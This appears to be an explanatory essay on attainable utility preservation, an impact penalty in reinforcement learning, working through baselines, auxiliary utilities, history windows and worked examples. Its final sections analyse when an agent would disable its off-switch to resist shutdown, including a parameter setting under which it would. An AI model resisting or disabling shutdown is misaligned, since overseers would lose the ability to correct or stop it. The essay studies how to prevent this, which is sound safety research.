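# Impact penalties in reinforcement learning: the choice of auxiliary utilities and how much history they read

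## How an impact penalty measures change in what an agent can achieve

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and learns to prefer the actions that bring the most reward over time. An impact penalty reduces this reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change things. Designers hope that an agent with a badly written goal will then do small bad things instead of large ones. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner proposed in 2018, is one such penalty. AUP measures change by how much an action raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve a set of goals it is not pursuing.

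Someone has to choose those other goals and decide what they are about. In the 2018 version, each goal is a score based only on what the agent does and sees from now on. Leaving out the earlier history has some odd consequences, which depend on details of the formulas.

### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change that the task did not require and the designer did not want.

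Subtracting reward for breaking the vase protects only the vase. The robot might also scratch the furniture or bump into a person, and nobody can list everything that could go wrong in a room, let alone in a city. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), call such lists labour-intensive and brittle.

A penalty on large changes coarsely approximates the part of the reward that designers are most likely to get wrong. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans split the reward that a designer would ideally write into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. The task part is fairly easy, since the designer built the agent with a task in mind. The environment part is harder, because it has to cover everything else that might happen. They connect this difficulty with the frame problem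 of early AI research, the problem of stating everything that stays the same when something happens. People have already arranged most rooms, roads and offices to suit themselves, so the environment part mostly amounts to "leave things as they are".

An impact penalty is a coarse measure, since many changes are harmless and some are good. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna what separates deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city from other effects on the weather, except that people care about it more. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) quotes Shah making the point that a measure will struggle to be free of values, block every catastrophic plan, and still let the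 agent do something useful, all at once. Turner claimed in 2018 that AUP needs no judgement about which effects are good or bad. If Shah and Krakovna are right, values have to enter somewhere, and the choice of auxiliary goals is an obvious place.

A penalty also differs from a prohibition because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette too. A penalty would outweigh the small benefit of saving time by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

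### Doing nothing as the baseline

An impact penalty measures change by comparing the world with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state, and Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show what is wrong with it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it if it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But once the dish is eaten, the world cannot return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized no matter who caused the change. With this baseline, both relative reachability (below) and the attainable utility measure led the agent to take the sushi off the belt.

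A designer could compare the world with how it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. This avoids the sushi problem but creates another. Suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall off the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and they found it with every penalty that counted increases as well as decreases.

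AUP compares each action with doing nothing *at that step*, taking the past as given. The designer designates one action as the null action, written ∅, to represent doing nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so AUP penalises putting it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same difference in value between an action and the null action, but penalises only actions with harmful effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cautions that this literature uses doing nothing as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of good performance.

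Doing nothing isn't always a safe reference point either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any given moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues regard designing a safe baseline for continuous control tasks as an open problem. They also point out that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable. An agent that goes out shopping and leaves the front door open may let in a wind that knocks over a vase. With a step-by-step baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel any of that penalty.

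### Reachable states and attainable goals

With a baseline settled, the designer still has to say how far the world is from it. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in June 2018, uses the *states* of the world that the agent could still get to. Write $R(x;y)$ for the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$: it is 1 when the two are the same, shrinks (with discounting) as the journey gets longer, and is 0 when no journey exists. If $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ the baseline state and $S$ the set of all states, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

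$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Relative reachability penalises pushing a box into a corner, where it sticks, more than pushing it along a wall, because the corner cuts off more states. AUP, which followed later in 2018, measures how well the agent could do at various goals instead of which states it can reach, and it counts gains as well as losses. The two measures nearly coincide if there is one goal per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, which is why Krakovna and colleagues describe attainable utility as a generalisation of relative reachability under certain conditions. Relative reachability requires a list of states and an agent that can tell which one it is in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) criticises existing impact measures as a group for this requirement, because advanced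 agents work in open-ended environments that they cannot fully observe. In theory, the 2018 form of AUP avoids the difficulty, since its definition does not refer to states.

### Histories, models and attainable utility

The agent instead has a record of its actions and observations. At each time step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$. The sequence so far, $a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_to_t$, is the history, written $h_{1:t}$, and the part before step $t$ is $h_{<t}$. A window is a stretch that starts later, such as $h_{t:t+m}$, which contains only the actions and observations from step $t$ to step $t+m$. The agent also has a model $p(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next observation given the history before step $t$ and the action $a_t$.

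A utility function $u$ takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1. It returns 0 for an empty record, which matters because an agent that has been switched off receives no further observations. The agent's own utility function is $u_A$. The others, called auxiliary utilities, serve only to measure impact.

The attainable utility $Q_u$ is the score that the agent could expect on $u$ if, after the action under consideration, it devoted itself entirely to $u$ for the next $m$ steps:

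$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb E_{o_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\,\mathbb E_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\,\mathbb E_{o_{t+m}}\big[u(h_{t:t+m})\big]$$

This is an expectimax, which alternates averages and maximums, and it is easiest to read from the right. The calculation starts by scoring a complete window with $u$, then works backwards. Each $\mathbb E_{o_i}$ averages over what the agent might observe at step $i$, using the model's probabilities $p(o_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent has observed by then. For example, suppose an action leads to a red light or a green light with equal probability. After red, the agent's best next action earns a score of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise; after green, the probability of scoring 1 is 0.9. The attainable utility of the first action is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

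$Q_u$ measures how much utility, as scored by $u$, the agent can still gain. It is like the money a person could earn in the coming year, which doesn't include what they already have in the bank.

The penalty also measures change in the *agent's* prospects. People presumably care about their own ability to get what they want, and the 2018 proposal uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for that. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes as a limitation that AUP protects the agent's own options.

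### The penalty

Suppose that the agent is considering a plan, a sequence of actions from step $t$ to step $t+n$. For each action $a_{t+k}$ in the plan it compares two continuations, which are identical up to that point. In one, $h_\text{action}$, the agent takes $a_{t+k}$ and then does nothing until the end of the plan. In the other, $h_\text{inaction}$, it does nothing from step $t+k$ onward. The penalty for the action is the weighted sum, over the auxiliary set $\mathcal U$, of the absolute differences in attainable utility between the two:

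$$P_k=\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}w_u\,\big|\,\bar Q_u(h_\text{action})-\bar Q_u(h_\text{inaction})\big|,\qquad w_u=2^{-\ell(u)}$$

Here $P_k$ is the penalty for $a_{t+k}$, and the bar over $Q_u$ marks an average over what the model predicts the agent will observe while it waits. In the full theoretical version, $\mathcal U$ contains every computable utility function, and $\ell(u)$ is the length of a program that computes $u$, so simpler utility functions get more weight. Nobody can calculate this version in practice, so the worked examples use a handful of utility functions with equal weights.

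AUP takes the absolute value of the change so that it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent turns all the available metal into paperclips, it can no longer use that metal for anything else, and its attainable utilities fall. Taking control of a power station raises them, because the agent can then better achieve almost any goal. Turner wanted both to count as impact, since an agent that quietly collects resources is at least as worrying as one that wastes them.

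Suppose an agent plans to open a door, cross a room and sit down. It first compares opening the door and then waiting for two steps with waiting for all three. With the door open, it compares crossing the room and then waiting for one step with waiting for two. After crossing, it compares sitting down with waiting for one step. Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so by the triangle inequality the sum of the differences is at least as large as the difference between the whole plan and doing nothing. Dividing a plan into finer steps therefore never lowers its total penalty. Undoing an action doesn't lower the total either, because each difference is an absolute value and can't be negative.

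The long-term penalty measures attainable utility at the end of the plan, which gives slow effects time to appear. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, its ability to have an intact vase is hardly diminished a moment later, because it could take the vase off again. After some steps of waiting, the vase is on the floor and the loss shows. But this penalty can miss impacts that fade, such as a temporary improvement to the agent's own abilities, which may be gone by the time the waiting ends. The immediate penalty therefore starts measuring at the step right after the action. Turner suggested taking the larger of the two penalties, provided that the horizon $m$ is long enough. Krakovna and colleagues found that a comparison at one chosen moment still misses delayed effects that come after it. Their variant compares the two continuations at every later step, with a discount for distance.

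### Units and a budget

A raw penalty of 0.03 means nothing by itself. To give it a scale, the 2018 proposal adds a reference action: a device that, on a signal from the agent, uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The immediate penalty for sending that signal is the ImpactUnit. The agent estimates it afresh at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value found so far, to guard against a moment at which making a paperclip happens to be a momentous thing to do. The designer then picks a whole number $N$, and the agent's utility for a plan becomes

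$$u'_A=u_A-\frac{P_0+P_1+\cdots+P_n}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

Both utilities score the whole history up to the end of the plan. Since $u_A$ never exceeds 1, and doing nothing incurs no penalty and scores at least 0, the agent always prefers inaction to a plan whose scaled penalties add up to more than 1. $N$ in effect limits a plan's total impact, measured in paperclips' worth of impact. Turner advised starting with a low $N$ and raising it until the agent becomes useful, which relies on the people in charge to stop raising it at that point.

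Two rules protect the scale. Any action that the agent expects to increase the ImpactUnit gets a flat penalty of 1.01, just enough to rule it out. If the ImpactUnit is zero, every action except ∅ gets the same penalty, so the agent does nothing.

The formula also ignores past penalties, because the agent plans again at every step and each new plan counts only the penalties still to come. If pressing a button carried a small penalty and a fair chance of a large payoff, an unlucky agent could keep pressing it forever. To prevent this, the agent keeps a running total of past impacts and subtracts it from the score of any plan that contains an action other than ∅. The corrected utility is $u''_A$. The agent chooses its next action by running an expectimax with $u''_A(h_{1:T})$ as the score, where $T$ is the last step of the current epoch, a very long fixed period (a hundred years in the original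 illustration).

### Paint and a closet

The smallest worked example from 2018 has an agent in the corner of a grid. A bucket of red paint is in the next square, and a closet with a one-way door is below the agent. The agent has three actions: do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the neighbouring square red (*paint*), or go into the closet permanently (*enter*). The auxiliary set has four utilities, each with weight ¼. Each utility is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The four conditions are that the square is painted, the square is not painted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is not in the closet. The agent's own goal is for the square to be painted, $N$ is 1, the ImpactUnit is 0.5, and there are no past impacts.

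If the agent does nothing, all four conditions remain within its power, so every attainable utility is 1. Painting the square puts "not painted" out of reach and leaves the other three alone:

$$\text{Penalty}(\text{paint})=\tfrac14\big(|1-1|+|1-0|+|1-1|+|1-1|\big)=\tfrac14$$

Entering the closet puts two conditions out of reach, since the agent can no longer get at the bucket and can no longer be outside:

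$$\text{Penalty}(\text{enter})=\tfrac14\big(|1-0|+|1-1|+|1-1|+|1-0|\big)=\tfrac12$$

Dividing by $N$ × ImpactUnit = 0.5 doubles both figures.

| Action | Painted | Not painted | In closet | Not in closet | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Own utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Enter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

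So the agent paints. The baseline now includes the loss of "not painted", so the agent receives no further penalty for it. Entering the closet would now remove only its ability to be outside, which gives a penalty of ¼ and a scaled penalty of ½, and would not increase the agent's own utility. Painting and then entering totals 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, while painting and then standing still totals ½, so the agent stands still.

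The result depends heavily on the scale. With an ImpactUnit of 0.2, painting would be worth 1 − 0.25/0.2 = −0.25, and the agent would leave the bucket alone. Raising $N$ to 2 would bring the total to 0.375, and the agent would paint. The auxiliary set matters at least as much. The penalty for painting comes entirely from one utility, "not painted". Without it, a permanent red stain on the floor would count as no impact. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a designer need not list what matters. Turner hoped that the particular choice of goals would be unimportant if the set was broad enough, though the set of four used here is not broad.

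### Where history enters

In the table, after the bucket has tipped over, the agent's ability to have a painted square is 1 and its ability to have an unpainted one is 0. These values are correct only if the later observations show a red square, because the auxiliary utilities score a window, and a window that opens after the spill doesn't include the act of painting. If the agent couldn't see the floor from inside the closet, the values for entering after painting would have to be recalculated.

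History can enter the AUP calculation through the model, the choice of action and the auxiliary utilities. The model uses the whole history, because the averages in the formula for $Q_u$ use $p(o_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$, and $h_{<i}$ goes back to the first step. An agent that remembers knocking over the bucket will therefore predict red when it looks. The choice of action also uses the whole history, since the agent's own utility scores $h_{1:T}$, from the first step to the end of the epoch, and the running total of past impacts also carries information from earlier steps. Only the auxiliary utilities leave out the earlier history, since $u(h_{t:t+m})$ starts at step $t$. The past can affect them only by changing what the agent expects to observe from then on, or what it can still do about it.

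In the paint example, "painted" is both the agent's own goal and an auxiliary utility. The goal is evaluated on the full history, including the moment the bucket tipped over, while the auxiliary utility is evaluated on a window that excludes that moment. Leaving out the spill causes no problem here because the floor stays red and the agent can see it.

The alternative is to replace $u(h_{t:t+m})$ in the formula with $u(h_{1:t+m})$, so that each utility reads the whole history. The argument for keeping the shorter window is that an impact measure should track what the agent can still do, whatever it has done before. But some goals depend on what happened earlier. A goal that the agent can achieve only once looks achievable again as soon as the window moves on, and a change that doesn't affect later observations may not affect the auxiliary utilities at all. Later versions of AUP avoid the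 choice by scoring rewards on the present state of the environment. The penalty that Barnett gives from Turner's follow-up work is $\sum_r|Q_r(s,a)-Q_r(s,\varnothing)|$, which uses a state $s$ where the 2018 formula used a history.

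## A goal that can be achieved only once

Some goals depend on how often something happens over an agent's whole life. In the online discussion of Turner's proposal, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that a utility function applied to a window can't express "do X exactly once", because the window leaves out any X that came before it.

Shah's first example was the goal of doing X exactly once, on the first time step. The obvious utility function gives 1 if the first action in the record is X, and 0 otherwise. But when AUP applies this function to a window, it checks the first action in the window instead. An agent that did X years ago, and could do it again now, gets an attainable utility of 1 for doing it now. Shah granted that the agent might still choose its actions sensibly, since that choice uses the full history. He objected to the attainable utilities, and therefore to the penalty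 computed from them.

Turner didn't see the problem, since attainable utility is supposed to measure future ability. He asked whether your ability to do jumping jacks should stay high after you cripple yourself, just because you had already done many. Shah made the example precise with a goal of doing exactly five jumping jacks over the entire history of the universe. Once the agent has done five, the goal is complete, but a utility applied to a new window treats the agent as though it had never done a jumping jack.

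### Five jacks, an injury and a sixth

Let $u_5$ be 1 if the record shows exactly five completed jumping jacks and 0 otherwise. A jack counts as completed only if the agent's observations confirm it. An agent always controls its own actions, so it can send the command to jump even with a broken leg. If $u_5$ counted commands, no injury would affect the agent's ability to achieve it.

The agent has done five jumping jacks. It can do one per step and stop at any time, and ten steps remain after its next action. For that action, it could do nothing, do a sixth jack, or injure itself so badly that it never jumps again.

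When the auxiliary utilities read the full history and the agent does nothing, the count stays at five. The agent can then attain a utility of 1 for $u_5$ by leaving the count there. An injury also leaves the count at five, so the attainable utility is again 1. A sixth jack raises the count to six, and nothing can bring it back down, so the attainable utility falls to 0.

If the window instead opens just after the action, the count starts again from zero. After doing nothing, the agent has ten steps in which to do five jacks, so its attainable utility is 1. The sixth jack falls outside the window, and the agent can still do five more after it, so the attainable utility is also 1. An injured agent can't do any jacks, so its attainable utility is 0.

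| Action after five jacks | Attainable $u_5$, full history | Penalty, full history | Attainable $u_5$, window | Penalty, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Injure itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do a sixth jack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the full history, the penalty therefore applies only to the sixth jack, and with the window it applies only to the injury. Shah's account of the case was slightly wrong. He wrote that after five jacks the utility would return 1 whatever the agent did, so the penalty should be zero, but this is true only of the injury and not of the sixth jack. It would be true of both if the goal were "at least five".

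The "at least five" version shows a weakness of using the full history. Once the agent has done five jacks, that utility stays at 1 and never adds to the penalty again. Permanent failure has the same effect. After a sixth jack, $u_5$ stays at 0, so the agent could break both legs without $u_5$ adding to the penalty. An agent that has run for a long time will have permanently achieved or failed many one-off goals, and full-history utilities for those goals will no longer measure anything.

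The penalty also depends on when the injury happens. Suppose the agent had hurt itself after three jacks. With the full history, doing nothing would leave two jacks to do and an attainable utility of 1, while the injury would fix the count at three and give 0. The penalty would therefore be 1, although the same injury two jacks later brings no penalty. The agent loses the same physical ability in both cases, so this seems to me a bad result for a measure meant to track ability.

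The window does not show that the limit was broken. How much this matters depends on why the designer wanted the limit. If a sixth jack would crack the floor, later observations will show the crack, and an auxiliary utility about the floor will register the change. A designer can also recover the count if something in the room records it, such as a wall counter that shows the agent's total number of jacks and that nobody can reset. The designer can then write a utility that is 1 if the counter reads five at the end of the window. After a sixth jack the counter reads six permanently, so the penalty is 1, while after an injury it still reads five, so the penalty is 0. These match the full-history penalties, even though the utility reads only the window.

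Shah's objection therefore applies to past events that leave no reliable trace in what the agent sees later. Such events aren't rare or trivial. For example, an agent playing Go online might secretly replace its opponent with a computer program.

### When the agent's own goal is the auxiliary goal

Turner's 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, suggests a special case in which the auxiliary set contains only the agent's own utility function. The agent then tries to score well on its goal without changing its ability to do so. This case can use both the full history, to compute the agent's own utility, and the window, to compute the penalty.

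Let the agent's own goal be $u_5$, with a weight of 1 in the penalty, and set $N$ × ImpactUnit to 0.5, as in the paint example. After five jacks, doing nothing is worth 1. Injury leaves the agent's own score at 1 but carries a scaled penalty of 1/0.5 = 2, for a total of −1. A sixth jack carries no penalty but lowers that score to 0. The agent therefore does nothing, as a designer would want.

With the full history in both places, doing nothing is still worth 1 and the sixth jack is worth 0 − 2 = −2. But injury is now worth 1 − 0 = 1, the same as doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to avoid injury.

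In a later review of the post on the same forum, TurnTrout (Turner's username) wrote that he would now present the argument using a similar idea, in which the agent penalises itself for becoming *more* able to maximise its own utility function. A penalty on gains alone would not apply to the injury, which is a loss.

### The newly arrived agent

In his second reply to Shah, Turner pictured attainable utility differently, with an alien agent that starts pursuing each auxiliary utility when the window opens. It wouldn't make sense for the alien to take credit for jumping jacks that someone else did. Turner added that people don't generally worry about when a designer starts an agent, even though an agent started later experiences a different stretch of history.

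The alien takes over the agent's model of the world along with its body, so it knows that the leg is broken, which doors are locked and how many jacks the agent has done. The only thing it starts without is the agent's score.

The point about starting times seems to be the stronger part of the reply. Suppose a designer starts one robot in the morning, and it does five jacks. At noon the designer starts a second robot with an identical body and tells it everything the first one knows. Both then break a leg. With the full history, $u_5$ gives the first robot a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 1, although they have lost the same abilities. Strictly speaking, the full history doesn't capture Shah's goal either, because he asked for five jacks in the entire history of the universe, and the agent's record starts only when someone switches it on.

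Shah said that the alien picture basically convinced him that the point wasn't worth dwelling on, though he kept some "residual feelings of weirdness". Earlier in the exchange, he had said that Turner could change his mind about an objection like this by showing either that the proposal captures the underlying concept in all possible cases or that the concept isn't important. The alien picture does the second. It gives a reason to think that an impact penalty doesn't need a utility for "exactly once, ever", though it doesn't show how to write one on a window.

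Another participant in the discussion objected that if utilities score windows without any context, Turner can no longer describe AUP as penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Turner answered that the goal is to do five jumping jacks, and AUP measures the agent's ability to do them. This works if the goal means "do five, starting now", but not if it means "do five in total". Many ordinary goals are of the second kind, such as finishing a half-written book or voting only once in an election. Goals that start now are probably good enough if the auxiliary utilities serve as a rough gauge of the agent's power, but leaving out goals that depend on the past is harder to justify if the utilities are supposed to stand in for things that people want.

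When the horizon is short, a penalty computed from the window can also miss an injury that stops the agent from finishing its work. Suppose the agent that has done three jacks has only two steps left after its next action. With the full history, doing nothing now still leaves time for the last two jacks, so the attainable utility is 1. An injury reduces it to 0, so the penalty is 1. The alien has to do all five jacks in two steps, which is impossible with or without a working leg. Its attainable utility is 0 either way, so the injury adds no penalty. Turner's theoretical version mostly avoids this problem because he set the horizon to at least the length of an epoch, but a practical version with a horizon of a few dozen steps might not.

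### Whether the window includes the action

So far the window has started just after the action. *Towards a New Impact Measure* isn't entirely clear about where it starts. Its text describes attainable utility as covering only what happens after the agent's plan ends, but its formula scores $h_{t:t+m}$, which begins with the action $a_t$. Turner wrote in the discussion that he had wavered on whether to include the plan's last step in the calculation.

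For the sixth jack it makes no difference. If the window includes that jack, the count starts at one, and the agent has time to do four more. But it makes a large difference to a goal of the form "never do X". Take a utility that is 1 if the record contains no breaking of a vase, and suppose the agent is about to break one:

- If the window opens after the break, the agent can easily avoid breaking anything else, so the attainable utility is 1, the same as after doing nothing. The penalty is 0.
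- If the window opens with the break, the attainable utility is 0 instead of 1, and the penalty is 1. The same goes for every later vase.
- With the full history, the penalty is 1 for the first vase. After that the utility is stuck at 0, and the agent can break all the others without any further penalty from it.

A utility that rewards having an intact vase in view would help in all of these cases, as long as the agent would otherwise have seen the vase again.

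### When the past cancels

For many utility functions, it makes no practical difference whether the utility is applied to the full history or only to the window. The simplest, such as "the square is red at the end", depend only on the last observation. The full history and the window end with the same observation, so they always get the same score, and the penalties are identical.

Additive utilities are a larger class. A utility is additive if it is a sum of separate scores, one for each time step:

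$$u(h_{i:j})=\sum_{s=i}^{j} r_s$$

Here $r_s$ is the score for step $s$, and it depends only on the action and observation at that step. (The scores have to be small enough that even the longest record stays between 0 and 1.)

Suppose the agent is considering an action $a$ at step $t$. Write $C$ for everything it has already scored before that step. For either option $b$, which is $a$ or the null action ∅, let $g(b)$ be the expected score on step $t$ itself, and let $F(b)$ be the expected total from step $t+1$ to the horizon if the agent maximises $u$ from then on. With the full history, the attainable utility is

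$$Q^{\text{full}}_u(b)=C+g(b)+F(b)$$

The constant $C$ comes out of the whole expectimax. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best, and it raises both the maximum and the average by exactly that number. Both options share the same past, so subtracting one attainable utility from the other removes it:

$$Q^{\text{full}}_u(a)-Q^{\text{full}}_u(\varnothing)=\big[g(a)-g(\varnothing)\big]+\big[F(a)-F(\varnothing)\big]$$

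A window that starts with the action and ends at the same horizon gives exactly this difference. A window that starts one step later leaves out the two $g$ terms, so it gives the same difference if the action and ∅ earn the same score on the step when the agent takes them.

For example, let an auxiliary utility be worth 0.01 for every coin that the agent picks up. The agent has already picked up 30 coins, and 8 more are within reach. It is considering closing a gate, which would leave only 5 within reach. Closing the gate doesn't pick up any coins, and neither does waiting. The immediate penalty with the full history is

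$$\big|(0.30+0.05)-(0.30+0.08)\big|=0.03$$

and with the window it is |0.05 − 0.08| = 0.03. It would be the same if the agent had started with no coins or with 60.

If the agent picked up an extra coin in the same step as it closed the gate, the full history would give |0.36 − 0.38| = 0.02. A window that started with the action would give |0.06 − 0.08| = 0.02, and one that started just after it would still give 0.03. For the immediate penalty, only that one step can make the results differ.

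The contribution of past actions didn't cancel in the jumping-jack example because the utility isn't additive. Two sets of five jacks score 1 each when counted separately, but all ten together score 0 rather than 2.

A designer might keep the utility between 0 and 1 by dividing the total score by the length of the record. The past still cancels, but using the full history means dividing what is left by a larger number. With 90 steps behind the agent and 10 ahead, the full-history penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a ten-step window. If every auxiliary utility is an average of this kind, the current estimate of the ImpactUnit shrinks by the same factor, so dividing the penalty by it would undo most of the effect.

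In his follow-up work, Turner based the general definition of attainable utility on the full history, from the first step to a fixed last step, instead of the window. The state-based rewards in his experiments are additive, so this change did not affect comparisons of a single step.

### Scores earned while waiting

The cancellation is less complete in the long-term penalty, where the window starts only at the end of the plan. Anything the agent scores while it waits counts in the full history but not in the window.

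Let $\Delta G$ be the difference that the action makes to the expected score between the action and the opening of the window, and let $\Delta F$ be the difference it makes to the best expected score after that. The penalties from this one utility, before weighting, are

$$P^{\text{full}}=|\Delta G+\Delta F|,\qquad P^{\text{window}}=|\Delta F|$$

They can differ by at most $|\Delta G|$. The possible difference tends to be larger for longer plans, because scores have more time to build up.

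Suppose the agent with 30 coins can start a dispenser, but only at this step. The dispenser would drop one coin into its tray on each of the next three steps, while the agent waits, and then stop. The other 8 coins stay within reach throughout. With the full history, the long-term penalty for starting the dispenser is

$$\big|(0.30+0.03+0.08)-(0.30+0.08)\big|=0.03$$

With the window, it is |0.08 − 0.08| = 0, because the three coins arrive before the window opens and the agent's prospects afterwards are the same.

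The penalty can also be zero with the full history and positive with the window. Suppose the dispenser takes its three coins from the 8 that the agent could have collected later, so that only 5 remain. The full history gives |(0.30 + 0.03 + 0.05) − (0.30 + 0.08)| = 0, because the agent ends up with 38 coins either way. The window gives |0.05 − 0.08| = 0.03, because the agent has three fewer coins left to collect.

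Turner's suggestion of taking the larger of the immediate and long-term penalties helps with the first dispenser. The immediate window opens before the coins arrive, so the comparison is between 11 coins still to come and 8, which gives the missing 0.03. The two versions still differ on the second dispenser. The immediate penalty is 0 for both, since 8 coins are still to come either way, so the larger penalty remains 0.03 with the window and 0 with the full history.

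## An agent that expects to be switched off

Any window that starts after an agent's shutdown is empty, so every utility function assigns it 0. Shutdown therefore sets all the attainable utilities to 0, whatever the auxiliary goals are. This doesn't happen when the utilities are computed on the full history, which still includes everything before the shutdown. An agent that did exactly five jumping jacks before shutdown permanently keeps its score of 1 on $u_5$.

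Turner wanted AUP to stop agents from resisting shutdown. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up as "You can't get coffee if you're dead". If shutdown eliminates every attainable utility, preventing an expected shutdown restores them all. AUP counts these gains as impact, so the agent receives a large penalty for preventing the shutdown.

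Scoring shutdown as 0 makes sense in Turner's alien picture, since an alien in a switched-off robot can't achieve anything. It is less natural for some individual goals. An empty record contains no broken vases, so it would ordinarily get the maximum score for the goal of never breaking a vase. Turner's rule gives it 0, so no auxiliary utility can treat shutdown as a success.

### The off-switch example

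TurnTrout works through a small case with three squares in a row. The agent is in the left square, a human stands above the centre one, and they take turns. The agent can do nothing, move left or right, disable its off-switch, or shut itself down. The human can do nothing or, if the switch still works, shut the agent off.

There are three auxiliary utilities, one each for the left, centre and right squares. Each has weight ⅓ and is 1 if the agent is in that square and 0 otherwise. The agent's own goal is to be in the left square, where it already is. $N$ is 1, the ImpactUnit is 0.5, and the horizon is three steps, which is enough to reach any square.

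Suppose the agent believes that the human is 95% likely to try to shut it off. If it does nothing, it has a 5% chance of staying on, and could then go to whichever square a utility rewards. Each attainable utility is therefore 0.05. If it disables the switch, each is 1:

$$\text{Penalty}(\text{disable})=\tfrac13\big(|1-0.05|+|1-0.05|+|1-0.05|\big)=0.95$$

If it shuts itself down, each is 0:

$$\text{Penalty}(\text{shutdown})=\tfrac13\big(|0-0.05|+|0-0.05|+|0-0.05|\big)=0.05$$

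| Action | Each attainable utility | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Own utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The agent leaves the switch alone and waits. Turner's explanation is that AUP makes the agent respect what it expects to happen anyway, so it neither escapes a likely shutdown nor brings one about. (The table follows his example in giving the agent 0 on its own goal after a shutdown. Strictly speaking, that goal is scored on the full history, so a designer would have to write this into it.)

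In a variant, the agent wants to reach the right square but is certain that the human will turn it off, so it can succeed only by disabling the switch. The post keeps the scaled penalty of 1.9 from the earlier case, but that figure was calculated for a 95% chance of shutdown. When shutdown is certain, doing nothing makes every attainable utility 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 and the scaled penalty is 2. The total is 1 − 2 = −1 instead of −0.9. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent still lets the human turn it off.

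Turner also considers an agent that is wrong about the human. In this version, the human has to spend a turn taking out the off-switch before pressing it, and the agent gives shutdown only a 0.1% chance. Disabling the switch would raise the agent's own expected utility by 0.001, at a scaled penalty of 0.002, so it does nothing. Once it sees the human take out the switch, shutdown is almost certain, and the scaled penalty for preventing it rises to almost 2. The agent compares its actions with what it expects now, so it has no reason to restore the future it expected earlier.

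This case needs the long-term penalty. After doing nothing for one step, the agent would still have time to disable the switch before the human presses it. An agent pursuing only one auxiliary goal would do so, which makes the immediate penalty for disabling the switch now about 0. The loss appears only if the comparison includes enough steps of inaction for the human to press the switch. Turner later acknowledged the same weakness in versions of AUP that compare an action with a single step of inaction, where preventing a shutdown due in five minutes incurs almost no penalty.

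In all these cases, if the probability of shutdown is $p$, disabling the switch raises the agent's own utility by $p$ and incurs a penalty of $p/(N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit})$. Because $p$ cancels, the agent should disable the switch whenever $N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}$ is greater than 1, however likely shutdown is. With an ImpactUnit of 0.5, it leaves the switch alone at $N=1$ but disables it at $N=3$. Turner expected real ImpactUnits to be small enough to keep this product well below 1, which is plausible for one paperclip's worth of energy.

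### The same switch with the full history

Three of the formal results from 2018 concern shutdown, and they depend on the empty window to different degrees.

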